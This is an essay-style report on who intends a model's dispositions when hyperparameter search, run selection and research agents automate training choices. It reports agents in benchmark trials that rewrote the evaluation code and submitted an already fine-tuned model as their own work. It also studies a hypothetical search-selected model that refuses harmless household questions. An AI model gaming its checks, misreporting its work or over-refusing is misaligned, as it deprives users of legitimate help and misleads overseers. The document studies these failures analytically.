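# Who decides what a model becomes when hyperparameter search, run selection and experiment design are automated

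## The choices around a training run and who used to make them

Developers make an AI model by training it. A learning algorithm runs examples through the model, measures how far each output falls from a target, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to shrink the gap. A training run is one complete execution of this procedure, from initial weights to a usable model. People have traditionally made all the choices around the run: what the model is for, which examples go in, how large each adjustment may be, when to stop, and which of several finished models to keep.

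Search algorithms now make some of those choices, and research agents make more of them. A research agent is a language-model system that proposes, codes, runs and interprets experiments. This change matters beyond efficiency because those choices help determine the finished model's dispositions, which are its stable tendencies to behave in certain ways under certain conditions. Examples include refusing dangerous requests and staying in an assigned character through a long conversation.

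### Weights, hyperparameters and the two loops

Hyperparameters are the settings that people or machines fix outside the learning algorithm. The usual example is the learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the weights. In *Hyperparameter Optimization*, Bischl, Binder and colleagues (2021) distinguish hyperparameters, which are inputs to the learner, from weights, which are its output.

That gives two loops. In the inner loop, the learning algorithm adjusts the weights within one run. The outer loop goes round whole runs: somebody or something proposes settings or an experiment, trains a model, evaluates it, keeps or discards it, and proposes again. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same pair of terms, with weights on the inside and hyperparameters on the outside. A survey, *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), treats the arrangement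 as one optimisation problem nested in another. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

$$\lambda^* = \arg\min_{\lambda \in \tilde\Lambda} L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(\lambda)\big), \qquad \theta^*(\lambda) = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{tr}}(\theta, \lambda)$$

The expression on the right is a training run. For given hyperparameters λ, it finds the weights θ with the smallest loss (measured error) on the training data. The expression on the left is the outer loop. It searches Λ̃, the set of options it may try, for the λ whose trained model does best on validation data, which are examples the training run did not use. If the outer loop judged models on the training data instead, it could pick settings that fit those examples too closely and fail on new ones. A search that repeatedly consults the same validation data can overfit to that data too, so careful experimenters keep a separate test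 set aside until the end.

The search space, the data and the two losses are inputs to the formula, and somebody has to choose them before either minimisation can start.

The two losses can also differ. Bischl and colleagues describe a common practice in which people choose the outer measure to suit their task, then train on a stand-in that takes less compute and that the learning algorithm can handle. The loop ranks runs by the outer measure, which is called the metric. For a language model, the metric is often the score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. The metric is usually a stand-in too. *AutoML to Date and Beyond* (Karmaker, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone who wants to predict how much people enjoy a mobile app but instead predicts the number of sessions per week, because that is easier to define.

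During a run, the software saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Run selection is the choice of which finished run or checkpoint to keep, continue or release.

For much of the field's history, people chose the settings for each training run by hand. They set hyperparameters by trial and error or left them at their defaults, as Klein, Seeger and Archambeau (2021) recount in *Dive into Deep Learning*. Google's *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* describes "an astonishing amount of toil and guesswork" and recipes that people rarely write down. Automatic search methods go back two or three decades, and automated machine learning (AutoML) built them into tools that also choose the type of model and sometimes prepare its inputs. Karmaker and colleagues rated the tools of 2020 from 0 to 6 by how many steps each one automated. They could name none at level 6, where the software would also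 formulate the task and recommend what to do with the results. Language-model agents instead write and run their own code, so nobody has to list the options in advance.

### One fine-tuning job, decision by decision

Developers turn a base language model, which only continues text, into an assistant that answers questions and calls software tools by fine-tuning it, which means giving it a further, much shorter round of training on chosen examples. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) records how a company team did this by hand for SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance* explains how a team can tune a model with an automated search. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave research agents the SmolLM3 base model and three others, with ten hours on a single data-centre GPU to improve each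 one.

| Decision | Hand tuning | AutoML | Research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The team | Domain experts and data scientists | People, in the brief |
| Data | The team | Data scientists | The agent |
| Loss or reward | The team | Data scientists | The agent picks the training loss; people fix the metric |
| Search space | The team, informally | People, in writing | The agent, inside the brief's limits |
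| Hyperparameters | The team | The search algorithm | The agent |
| Stopping point | The team | People set the number of trials | The agent, up to a time limit |
| Which run to keep | The team, by scores and by talking to the model | The algorithm ranks; people adopt | The agent |
| Next experiment | The team | The algorithm picks the next trial, people the next round's goal | The agent |
| Release | The organisation | Business leaders | Outside the agent's task |

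Hugging Face puts a model's purpose ahead of every technical decision. Its team wanted a model small enough to run on a device, so it chose three billion weights and a conventional architecture. AutoML rarely includes this step, known as task formulation. *A General Recipe for Automated Machine Learning in Practice* (2023) found only two works that did, among those it reviewed. Karmaker and colleagues describe task formulation as a long manual back-and-forth between the data scientist and a business expert. In PostTrainBench, the purpose comes from the research brief, which is the written instructions, limits and metric that people give an agent. The brief specifies one base model and one benchmark, and the agent has to raise the model's score.

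On data the columns part company. The SmolLM3 team compared three mixtures of examples. When the model failed to switch its reasoning mode on after the first turn of a conversation, the engineers built a new data set aimed at exactly that failing. An AutoML system typically starts work only after a data scientist has compiled the training and test sets. The agents in PostTrainBench get no training data, no starter code and no suggested settings, and have to find, filter or generate examples themselves. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TREX*, built a comparable agent system for fine-tuning, and there too the agent may ignore whatever training data people supply. (They use "inner loop" for one full round of planning, training and analysis by the agents, which is a part of the outer loop in the sense used here.)

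How to compute the loss is a less visible choice. For SmolLM3, the engineers could compute it on every word of a training conversation or only on the assistant's replies. They preferred the replies, since a model that also trains on the user's words partly learns to autocomplete questions. Agents in PostTrainBench make such choices on their own, and some wrote their own reward functions, which score the model's answers during training. They may not change the evaluation code.

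AutoML is mainly concerned with the search space and hyperparameters. The SmolLM3 team began with a reasonable guess (a learning rate of 0.00001, batches of 128 examples, one pass through the data), checked that training was stable, and then tried other learning rates. Each of the early runs took between 30 and 90 minutes on eight GPUs, so the team had time to try several. Under Google's procedure, a person decides which hyperparameters may vary and over what range, and an algorithm samples the trials. Some algorithms, such as population-based training, also change the settings during runs. If the best trials cluster at the edge of the range, Google advises widening it and searching again, which assumes that somebody looks at the plot. Google also rules out searching the entire space of configurations, because it considers the space too large for any existing algorithm to cover without human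 guidance.

Ma and colleagues present TREX as a way to move beyond predefined search spaces of this kind, but an agent still has a search space.

The PostTrainBench brief forbids training on the test data, altering the evaluation code and fine-tuning any model other than the one provided, but it lists no permitted learning rates.

In one recorded run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to make the Gemma-3-4B base model better at writing Python functions. It found a coding data set on the web, wrote a filter to keep test problems out, and started training on about 203,000 examples. Training timed out well before it finished. With about four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a run, repaired a missing file, trained again on 30,000 examples, got a better score, and submitted that last model. Over nine hours and twenty minutes, the agent decided when to stop, which experiment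 to try next and which run to keep, without any human intervention. *TrainExplorer* (2026) uses the same arrangement and ten-hour limit with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) mass-produces practice tasks of this kind so that a model can be trained in the skill.

The SmolLM3 team judged its runs by talking to the model as well as by benchmark scores. An early version scored well enough, but when the engineers asked it to talk like a pirate, it didn't. A bug in their code had stripped the instructions about character from every training example. Fixing the bug did not change the scores, so an outer loop that ranked runs by those scores alone would not have favored the repaired model, even though the two versions clearly differed in disposition.

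The decision to release a model has shifted least from people to automated systems. Karmaker and colleagues describe business leaders agreeing to deploy a model, and *Fits and Starts* (2021), a study of AutoML in companies, reports that regulation and organisational practice require human oversight throughout the work. A PostTrainBench run ends when the agent submits a checkpoint, which Rank and colleagues then score on the test set. The benchmark does not include a release decision.

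### Two questions, and three senses of "wholly artificial"

People choose hyperparameter values when they tune by hand, choose ranges when they use AutoML, and write a brief when they use an agent. The developers, search procedures, agents and training algorithms together form one system, which this report calls the composite. As machines take over more of the choices in the table, does the composite become a wholly artificial goal-directed system, and how far does human intention still determine what the finished model is disposed to do?

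Who makes the choices and whether anyone intended the resulting dispositions are separate questions. A model could have the dispositions somebody had in mind even if machines made every choice in the table. People can also make every choice by hand and get a disposition that nobody wanted, as the SmolLM3 team did with the pirate. It helps to identify each choice's locus of intention, meaning the person or system whose purpose explains why the choice came out as it did. Whether a search algorithm can have a purpose depends on one's account of intention.

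"Wholly artificial" is also ambiguous. It can mean that no person performs a step (the step sense), that no person set the goal (the goal sense), or that no person is both able and inclined to correct the loop (the correction sense).

The step sense is the easiest to measure. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) rates research tasks by automation level, from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5. At level 4 the AI leads, doing most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects and approves the work. At level 5 it works from end to end with little or no human involvement. A PostTrainBench run is wholly artificial in the step sense while it lasts.

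This is not true in the goal sense, because people picked the benchmark. The agent sets many smaller goals for itself, such as finishing a run in the time left, but these are meant to improve the score specified in the brief. Epoch AI's scale does not measure this difference, so a task could reach level 5 whether a person or another machine asked for it.

The correction sense requires both the power to correct the loop and the disposition to use it, and either can be missing on its own. A supervisor who approves every output unread lacks the disposition, while an engineer who would object to what the loop is doing but never sees the logs lacks the power. The answer may also depend on the period considered. Nobody corrects a PostTrainBench agent during its ten hours, but people do make corrections between runs. When agents in early trials rewrote the evaluation code or submitted an already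 fine-tuned model as their own work, Rank and colleagues changed the instructions and added a second language model to audit the results.

Longer programmes mix the senses further. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes one agent that designed an image-recognition network over about ten weeks and roughly a hundred experiments. The agent made every tactical decision: which hypothesis to test, what code to change, which result to keep. The paper lists nine human interventions. The two researchers wrote the brief, gave the agent access to the scientific literature, moved it to harder data, told it to propose bolder ideas when progress stalled, and ended the programme. Counted by tactical steps, the work was almost entirely artificial, but people set its goal and corrected its course several times.

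## Philosophical analysis: can a developer intend what a search finds?

Even with all nine of Safdar and Saadeldin's interventions on record, we can still ask which features of the finished network they intended. Philosophers have several accounts of what it takes to intend something, and one invented case shows where those accounts differ.

A company wants an assistant for household questions. The lead developer writes a metric that averages a model's score on a general knowledge test and the share of dangerous requests it refuses. She starts a search over 200 fine-tuning runs, and run 143 scores highest. That model turns out to refuse far more requests than anyone asked for. It won't explain how to sharpen a kitchen knife, get rid of a wasps' nest or work out a child's dose of painkiller. The metric contained no harmless requests, so refusing them didn't lower the run's score. Did she intend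 to make an overcautious model, and does the answer change once she finds out how much it refuses?

### "The search picked it"

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting (quoted in O'Brien, *Actions and questions*). The reply "I did not know I was doing that" shows that the question does not apply. The reply "For no particular reason" does not rule the question out, because the speaker accepts that she was doing the thing and merely has no reason to offer. The same action has many descriptions, and a person may know what she is doing under some of them and not under others.

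Before anyone tests run 143, the developer can say why she is training 200 models. But if somebody asks why she is making a model that won't discuss kitchen knives, she can truthfully reply that she didn't know she was, so her action is not intentional under that description.

Once she knows, she may answer "The search picked it". That gives her reason for keeping run 143, since she wanted the highest score and used the search to find it. But if somebody asks why the model refuses so much, the same answer gives only a cause, much like Anscombe's example "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled". Anscombe also conceded that the line between reasons and causes is not always sharp, as in "I put it down because he told me to". A developer who habitually does what the search recommends is probably close to that line.

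Another of Anscombe's tests is that someone who does one thing in order to bring about another cannot claim that intention while accepting that the first won't lead to the second. If the developer becomes convinced that her search won't produce a high-scoring model, she has to give up either the search or her account of why she is running it, but she will carry on as before if she learns only that it won't produce a model that refuses to discuss knives.

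A stricter test comes from Anscombe's view that people know their own intentional actions without observing them. She imagines a man who directs the construction of a building he cannot see, purely by giving orders. *Practical Knowledge of What Happens* (Özaltun, 2016) takes this man as the model of an agent. On this reading, the agent is whoever settles what to do next at every step, so he is the agent even though the workmen carry the pillars. The developer falls short of this standard because she settled how many runs there would be and how to rank them, but the search settled each run's hyperparameters and the learning algorithm settled the weights. She found out about the refusals by trying the model, as a stranger would. Özaltun allows that there may be several acceptable ways to proceed at each step, but the orders still have to respond to the particular building going up, and a metric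 written before the first run cannot respond to what happens in run 143.

Anscombe's example of a shopping list gives a more practical way to tell when a developer comes to intend a trait that a search found. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention* that if the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects the list, whereas the shopper corrects the basket. A developer who discovers the refusals and retrains the model is treating her brief as a shopping list. If she only adds a line to the documentation, warning that the model may decline some household questions, she is keeping a record like the detective's. But if she copies that line into the brief for the next version, so that a model that discussed wasps' nests would count as faulty, she intends the trait, at least in that version.

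The hard case is the developer who knows about the refusals, releases the model anyway and doesn't care. Anscombe describes a man who pumps water into a house, knows that it is poisoned, and says he was only doing his job. She held that this is not the kind of answer that marks an action as intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) says instead that the man poisons the household intentionally although he doesn't intend to. The two views therefore differ on whether the indifferent developer makes an overcautious model intentionally, but she doesn't intend one on either view.

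### Settled ends and open means

Unlike Anscombe, who began with action, Michael Bratman began with plans. His *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) argues that intentions are typically parts of larger plans, which people use to coordinate their activities over time and with each other. These plans are partial, and according to *The Stability of Intentions*, the planner has to fill them in as time passes, with sub-plans about means that are at least as extensive as she believes she now needs. *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) describes a partial plan as settling some questions about the future, raising problems about means and filtering the solutions.

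Bratman's planner is a much closer match for the developer than the building director is. The developer aims to produce a high-scoring household assistant and has left the hyperparameters open, and planners ordinarily leave some means open. But Bratman's planner settles those means by reasoning further herself. When a search selects a learning rate instead, it becomes part of the developer's plan only if she adopts it, and adopting it doesn't commit her to every effect it has on the model.

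Bratman's account also explains why the discovery matters. Rational intentions have to be consistent with one another and with the planner's beliefs, so that she could carry out her whole plan if her beliefs were true. Suppose the developer intends to release run 143 and also intends the assistant to answer ordinary household questions. Before the tests, these intentions are consistent with her beliefs, although she couldn't in fact carry out both. After the tests, she can't rationally keep both if she leaves the model unchanged. She has to repair it, choose another run or give up part of her plan.

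Bratman's video game example shows how she could have obtained run 143 intentionally even though she had no idea which run would win. In the example, he plays two games at once, one with each hand, and tries in each to guide a missile into a target. He knows the games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets. Trying for both is still sensible, because each shot is difficult and either hit earns a reward. He hits target 1 through skill and in the way he was trying to, so he hits it intentionally. If that required an intention to hit target 1, he must also have intended to hit target 2, since he was trying equally hard for both. Having both intentions would be irrational, but his strategy is not. He concludes that a person can do something intentionally without having intended that very thing, as long as she intended something suitably related.

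The 200 runs are similar to Bratman's targets if only one of them can become the product. The developer could not rationally intend each run to be the one she releases, but when run 143 wins by the method she set up, she has obtained it intentionally. The comparison doesn't extend to the model's refusals of household questions, because she never aimed at them, whereas Bratman was aiming at target 1 the whole time.

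She might still have expected an overcautious model. Perhaps her last search with this metric also produced one, and she went ahead anyway. Bratman (1987) uses two bombers to distinguish expected effects from intended ones, in a passage that appears in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*. Terror Bomber bombs a school to kill the children and terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions plant, knowing that the blast will also destroy the school next door. Both expect the children to die, but only Terror Bomber intends it. The deaths are his means of terrorising the population, so he has to work out how to cause them. If the school were empty, he would need another plan, while Strategic Bomber would be relieved.

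We can therefore ask the developer whether she would switch to another run that scored as well without the extra refusals. If she would, the refusals are an expected side effect. If she is counting on them to impress a regulator, and would look for another way to get them if they disappeared, she intends them. Being pleased about them isn't enough, because in *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* an agent can expect and even want a side effect, provided that she does not act in order to bring it about.

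This view faces a difficulty when the choice is deliberate. Suppose the team compares run 143 with run 87, which scores slightly lower and answers questions about knives. They discuss the refusals at length and choose run 143. They seem to have decided on the whole package, and if people intend what they decide on, they intend the refusals too. Rozeboom, in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, describes two ways to avoid this conclusion. Gilbert Harman and Stewart Goetz deny that the decision covers the whole package, while Bratman denies that deciding on something always means intending it. Rozeboom thinks the first gives up too much, because it conflicts with the idea that decisions are the conclusions of deliberation. The second is in tension with a natural thought included in *Contrastive Intentions*, that choosing to do something involves forming an intention to do it.

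Bratman's answer seems better for this purpose because it distinguishes a team that tolerates the refusals for the sake of the score from a team that wants them. The two teams will do different things when they build the next version. OpenAI acted much like the first team in April 2025, when it released a GPT-4o update that tested well despite some testers' unease.

Everyday speech is a poor guide to what a developer intends. *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (Knobe, 2003) describes a company chairman who starts a programme purely for profit and doesn't care about a side effect he foresees. 82% of respondents said he harmed the environment intentionally when the side effect was harmful, but only 23% said he helped it intentionally when the side effect was beneficial. People would probably judge the developer the same way, and more harshly if a parent couldn't find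 out a safe dose. Bratman accepts that an interest in responsibility shapes what we call intentional, but he treats what a person intends as a separate question. The locus of intention concerns a purpose that explains a choice, so it should depend on what people intend, not on what others would blame them for.

### What produced the refusals

"The search picked it" may be a poor reason, but it could still be a good causal explanation. Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), distinguished the triggering cause of behaviour from its structuring cause. When a room cools and the heating comes on, the drop in temperature is the trigger. The electrician who wired the thermostat to the boiler is a structuring cause, because his work gave the drop in temperature that effect. When a user asks about knives and the model refuses, the question is the trigger. The structuring cause is whatever made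 the model refuse such questions.

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober imagines a room that only admits children who can read at a certain level. The admission test explains why everyone in the room reads at that level, but not why any particular child can. Similarly, run selection explains why the company ended up with an overcautious model, but not why run 143 became overcautious. That depends on the run's training examples, loss, hyperparameters and random seed. The distinction is less clear when a search uses earlier scores to choose later settings. If overcautious runs scored well early on and the search moved towards their settings, selection also helped to produce the trait in run 143.

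Sober also separates selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. He describes a toy that sorts balls by size through a series of holes. The smallest balls happen to be green, so the green ones end up at the bottom, but the toy selects for size, not colour. Run 143's refusals could likewise be incidental to a win on general knowledge, or they could be why it won. A model that refuses every request containing "knife" or "dose" will catch more dangerous requests, and this metric doesn't penalise it for refusing harmless ones. The developer can check whether refusals of harmless requests rise with the score across all 200 runs. A better test would change only the refusals and score the model again.

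If the refusals did raise the score, her metric is one of their structuring causes. That doesn't mean she intended them, because an electrician who crosses two wires by accident is also a structuring cause of what the heating does. Dretske's distinction helps find the choice that explains the trait, but we still need Anscombe's or Bratman's account of intention to decide whether the person who made it was aiming at the trait.

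Dretske also thought that when a system learns, an internal state can come to control its behaviour because of what that state indicates, and that the state's meaning then helps to explain what the system does. A thermostat, by contrast, has its job because people gave it one. If training made an internal signal control the model's refusals because the signal indicated danger, part of the explanation for those refusals would lie in the model's own history rather than in anything its developer thought. Separate formal tests are needed to decide whether this is enough to make the model, or the loop around it, an agent.

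### Functions that no designer had in mind

People also explain a trait by what it is for. Philosophers who study artifacts disagree about whether a function has to come from somebody's intention, so they would disagree about whether a model's overcaution has a function.

According to Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas's *Technical Functions* (2010), a designer works out a use plan, which is a series of actions by which someone can reach a goal with an artifact, and passes it on to users. The artifact's functions are the capacities for which the designer selected it, on justified grounds, as part of that plan. Run 143's functions are therefore to answer household questions and refuse dangerous ones. It also refuses to discuss wasps' nests, but this isn't one of its functions. That could change if the company began selling it as a cautious assistant for homes with small children, because caution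 would then be part of a use plan.

Amie Thomasson, in *Artifacts and Human Concepts* (2007), asks what makes something an artifact of a given kind, which is a slightly different question. She answers that its maker intended to make a thing of that kind and largely succeeded, which requires the maker to have a substantive idea of what such things are like. Since the success need not be complete, Run 143 can be a household assistant although its maker didn't foresee everything about it. If it refused nearly every question, the intention would have failed, and the company would have made something other than a household assistant.

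Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), explains function by history instead. In her basic case, a thing has a proper function if its ancestors did something that helps to explain why copies of them exist. Pumping blood is the heart's proper function, and nobody had to intend it. Millikan also lets new artifacts derive functions from their makers' intentions. Beth Preston, in *A Philosophy of Material Culture* (2013), gives designers' intentions a smaller role. She holds that a proper function comes from a history of reproduction, so a newly invented device has only the role it currently plays.

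Run 143 is a single overcautious run with hardly any history, so it doesn't show the disagreement well. Suppose the company builds next year's models from its weights, and the following year's from those. Customers keep buying the models because they rarely get anyone into trouble, but nobody at the company has noticed that this is why they sell. On the historical theories, refusing doubtful requests has become part of what these models are for. Houkes and Vermaas would have to deny this, because no designer selected the models for that capacity.

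Houkes and Vermaas object that history-based theories handle innovation badly, because the first working example of a new device surely has a function before anyone copies it. Preston objects to designer-based theories because many things acquire their established uses without a designer planning them. The choice between the theories matters less here than one implication of Millikan's and Preston's, that a trait can have a function no person intended. If they are right, an outer loop that copies successful runs could produce many such traits. Showing that a disposition persists because it earned high scores would not show that anyone meant the model to have it.

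### The gene that nobody could picture

American patent law has had to decide when a person searching for something has it in mind. For most of its history the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent, so courts had to date the mental part of inventing, which they call conception. Conception occurs when the inventor has formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention.

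*Amgen v. Chugai* (1991) concerned the gene for erythropoietin, a hormone that makes the body produce red blood cells. Edward Fritsch, at the rival firm Genetics Institute, had worked out a strategy for finding the gene in 1981. Fu-Kuen Lin at Amgen isolated it in 1983. The defendants argued that Fritsch had conceived the invention first. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, disagreed. It held that to conceive a gene, an inventor must be able to picture its detailed structure well enough to tell it from other materials, and must also have a way of obtaining it. An inventor who cannot do this in advance has not conceived the gene until he isolates it. Defining the gene as whatever produces erythropoietin was not enough, because the judges thought that someone with only this idea merely wishes to know which material has that property.

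"The run with the best score" is the same sort of idea. The developer can describe the model she wants by what it will do on her tests, but not in a way that distinguishes an overcautious winning model from a relaxed one.

Uncertainty about success alone would not have been an obstacle. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr* (1994) the same court held that a company's scientists had conceived the use of the drug AZT against HIV before anyone had shown that it worked in patients, because they already had the compound and the use in mind. Later tests only confirmed the idea. Similarly, a developer who writes "refuse any question about medicines" has the disposition in mind from the start, even if she doubts that training will achieve it.

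Patent law also requires recognition. In *Silvestri v. Grant* (1974), a dispute about a new form of the antibiotic ampicillin, the court ruled that someone who produces something by accident and without appreciating it has not invented it. This seems to support the simple view that a developer can intend a disposition found by search only once she has recognised and kept it.

Recognition does seem necessary for the developer to intend a trait she had not thought of before. Keeping the model as well is not enough, though. As in Strategic Bomber, she can know about the refusals and keep run 143 purely for its score. Unlike Lin, who had been looking for the erythropoietin gene when he isolated it, she was not looking for overcaution, so recognising it does not complete anything she was trying to do. Overcaution becomes part of what she intends only if she keeps the model at least partly because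 of it.

A developer's later explanation of why she kept a run can mislead. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg uses the distinction between motivating reasons, for which a person actually acts, and justifying reasons, which support the claim that she ought to. His example, borrowed from Zina Ward, is a politician who owns a nursing home company and votes for more generous healthcare for the elderly. Inequality may justify the vote, even though he cast it for profit. Similarly, if a developer kept run 143 for its score and then tells customers about her commitment to caution, that commitment may be a perfectly good justification, but it isn't why she kept the run.

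The comparison with patents is limited because courts required a definite idea partly to settle who invented something first. Ordinary intentions can be much vaguer. A person can intend to buy a house without picturing a particular one. The developer did intend to make a high-scoring assistant before run 143 existed. She later adopted the run's overcaution, which can explain why the model still has that trait at release but not how the trait arose during training.

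### Control without intention

Intention may be too strict a standard for people who build complicated systems. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for control that do not require anyone to have intended each result. They were concerned with who is responsible when an autonomous weapon causes wrongful harm. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, explains that putting a human in the loop is not sufficient because that person may be unable to influence the system or understand it.

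Their tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the relevant human moral reasons. Their tracing condition requires the way the system reaches decisions to connect to the technical and moral understanding of some relevant people. When many people build a system, only some of them need to meet the conditions.

Ratti adapts both conditions, tracking and tracing, to machine learning in science and calls the result epistemic control. He replaces moral reasons with the standards that a scientific community accepts, and what is controlled can be an instrument, an experiment, a method or a whole project. His example is the polymerase chain reaction, a standard way to copy DNA. Tracking holds if each step conforms to biologists' current standards, and tracing holds if some scientist can explain, in terms that biologists accept, how the result came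 about. Control is a matter of degree for Ratti, and it increases as either condition is met more fully.

Run 143 does poorly on tracking because the team's good reason for wanting ordinary questions answered made no difference to which run won. The failure resembles what Ratti calls a shortcut, as when a network sorts medical images into cancer and non-cancer using non-medical information left in the picture. A model that refuses every prompt containing the word "knife" would be using a shortcut to get a good safety score. Tracing holds in part, since anyone can see from the search log why run 143 ranked first, but possibly nobody can explain how its weights lead it to refuse.

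The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that neural networks build internal representations which people may be unable to interpret, and that this pushes humans out of the centre of science. Ratti replies that how much this matters depends on the goal. In cancer genomics, a large model may be useless for explaining how a tumour develops, because biologists cannot translate it into a mechanism. They can still use it to classify tumours, since they can compare its classes with clinical and laboratory measures. By the same reasoning, the developer can learn that run 143 refuses too much by asking it a few hundred harmless questions, without understanding its weights. Understanding them would matter more if she wanted to predict which new questions it will refuse.

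Ratti's other reply is that people make many choices around the opaque part, and that these choices embody values. One of his examples is a score called the F-beta measure, which happens to suit this case. Treat a refusal as the model's judgement that a request is dangerous. Recall, *R*, is the share of dangerous requests that it refuses. Precision, *P*, is the share of its refusals that concern dangerous requests. The measure combines them:

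$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Somebody has to choose β, and a larger value gives more weight to recall. In a test with 100 dangerous requests and 900 harmless ones, suppose a balanced model refuses 90 of the dangerous requests and 10 of the harmless ones. Its precision and recall are both 0.90, so it scores 0.90 whatever β is. A cautious model refuses 99 dangerous requests and 81 harmless ones, so its recall is 0.99 and its precision is 0.55. The cautious model scores lower than the balanced one when β is 2 (about 0.85) but higher when β is 3 (about 0.92).

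The person who typed 3 instead of 2 decided between those two dispositions. She may have thought hard about how many harmless requests she would let the model refuse in order to prevent one dangerous answer, or she may have copied the number from an old script. Tracking is much better in the first case, although the search and the winning model are the same in both.

Ratti does not conclude that scientists have full control, because machine learning also affects which standards they can apply. For example, its success at prediction can lead biologists away from mechanistic explanation. Automated search probably has a similar effect. A search that ranks runs by one number can only select for qualities that someone has found a way to score, and tact is much harder to score than the number of refusals.

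### Is setting an end enough?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think it gives the developer too much credit, since she only wrote a metric and started a search. If someone picks a holiday destination by throwing a dart at a map and it lands on Belgium, they intended to go on holiday but hardly intended to go to Belgium. Similarly, the sceptic would argue, setting a goal isn't enough to count as intending the result.

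The natural reply is that people delegate all the time. A woman asks a friend to buy her a reliable car for under £5,000, and he comes back with a green estate car. She meant to get a car like this and he followed her instructions, so nobody would say she got it by accident just because she didn't choose it herself. Similarly, Anscombe's building director intentionally puts up a building without laying any bricks. Bratman's account of partial plans explains how this is possible, since a person can settle on an end and leave the means for later or to someone else.

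I think the reply succeeds for the features that she asked for.

 

Her intention covers the car's reliability and price but not its colour, which she left to her friend. Similarly, the developer's intention covers run 143's high score but not its refusals.

Delegating to a search also differs from delegating to a friend. The friend knows many things about what she wants that she never told him. He won't buy a car whose doors don't open, and if he found nothing suitable in her price range, he would call her before buying. Her unspoken wishes therefore affect what she gets. The developer's unspoken wish that the assistant should discuss kitchen knives had no influence on the search, because it wasn't in the metric. Research agents fall somewhere in between. An agent that reads a brief in ordinary language can fill in some of what the brief omits, but the agents that rewrote the evaluation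 code in early PostTrainBench trials plainly didn't do what Rank and colleagues had in mind.

The friend can also answer for the choices left to him. If asked why the car is green, he may say he thought she would like it, so the intention behind the colour is his. But there may be no one whose purpose explains why run 143 is overcautious. Sterkenburg places the values in machine learning in the choices of human engineers, and doubts that it means much to speak of the algorithm's own choices. If he is right about search algorithms, handing a choice to one does not pass it to another mind with its own intentions. A research agent will at least answer when asked why it did something, but that answer may not give the actual reason.

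Delegation can make a person responsible for more than she intended. An employer may have to pay for the damage when her delivery driver crashes on his rounds, but that doesn't imply she intended the crash. The developer is likewise responsible for releasing a model that wouldn't tell a parent the right dose, even if nobody intended the model to be overcautious.

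## Formal theory: when does the outer loop count as an agent?

If nobody intended run 143 to be overcautious, perhaps the outer loop had a purpose of its own. It went through 200 runs and kept the one with the highest score, much as a person who wanted a high score would. Computer scientists have proposed several definitions of goal-directedness that don't require a mind, so we can check the loop against them without first settling what an intention is.

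### Bottle caps and searches

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a set of options, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Something can be optimised without being an optimiser. The paper's example is a bottle cap, whose designer searched through possible tools for one that would hold water in a bottle, though the cap itself does no searching. Since the definition concerns the algorithm a system runs, good results alone don't show that it is an optimiser.

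The outer loop easily meets this definition, because it searches a set of possible settings for the one that does best on its metric. It is a meta-optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' terms, a system whose task is to produce or tune another optimiser, which here is the learning algorithm inside each run. Even a hand-written list of 200 settings seems to qualify, as long as a script compares the scores and keeps the highest.

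Run 143 may well be the product of a search without doing any searching itself, despite its high training score. A network can sort images with a low error rate without searching when it labels a picture, and an assistant could refuse to discuss knives without searching either. A network could also learn to search, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and choosing one, but the objective of that search need not match the one that guided training. For example, a learner rewarded for reaching doors, in mazes where every door happens to be red, may end up heading for doors or for red things. Both earn the same reward, so its training scores can't distinguish them. The difference appears only when somebody puts it in a maze with blue doors.

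Hubinger and colleagues also warn against inferring goals from behaviour. Any object, even a brick or a bottle cap, behaves as if its objective were to do exactly what it does, so describing it that way tells us nothing about it.

The definition of an optimiser is therefore easy to meet, and the outer loop meets it with an objective that a person specified. Unlike a bottle-cap designer, the loop can also choose an objective for the learner inside it.

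### A reward that differs from the goal it serves

In reinforcement learning, a learner tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. People usually write the reward function. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, instead treated it as something to search for, using a model with two levels. At the upper level is a fitness function, *F*, which takes the complete history of a learner's life and returns a single number. At the lower level is a reward function, *R*, which pays the learner from moment to moment. The learner responds only to *R*. The best reward function is

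$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{E}\big[F(h_{R,E})\big]$$

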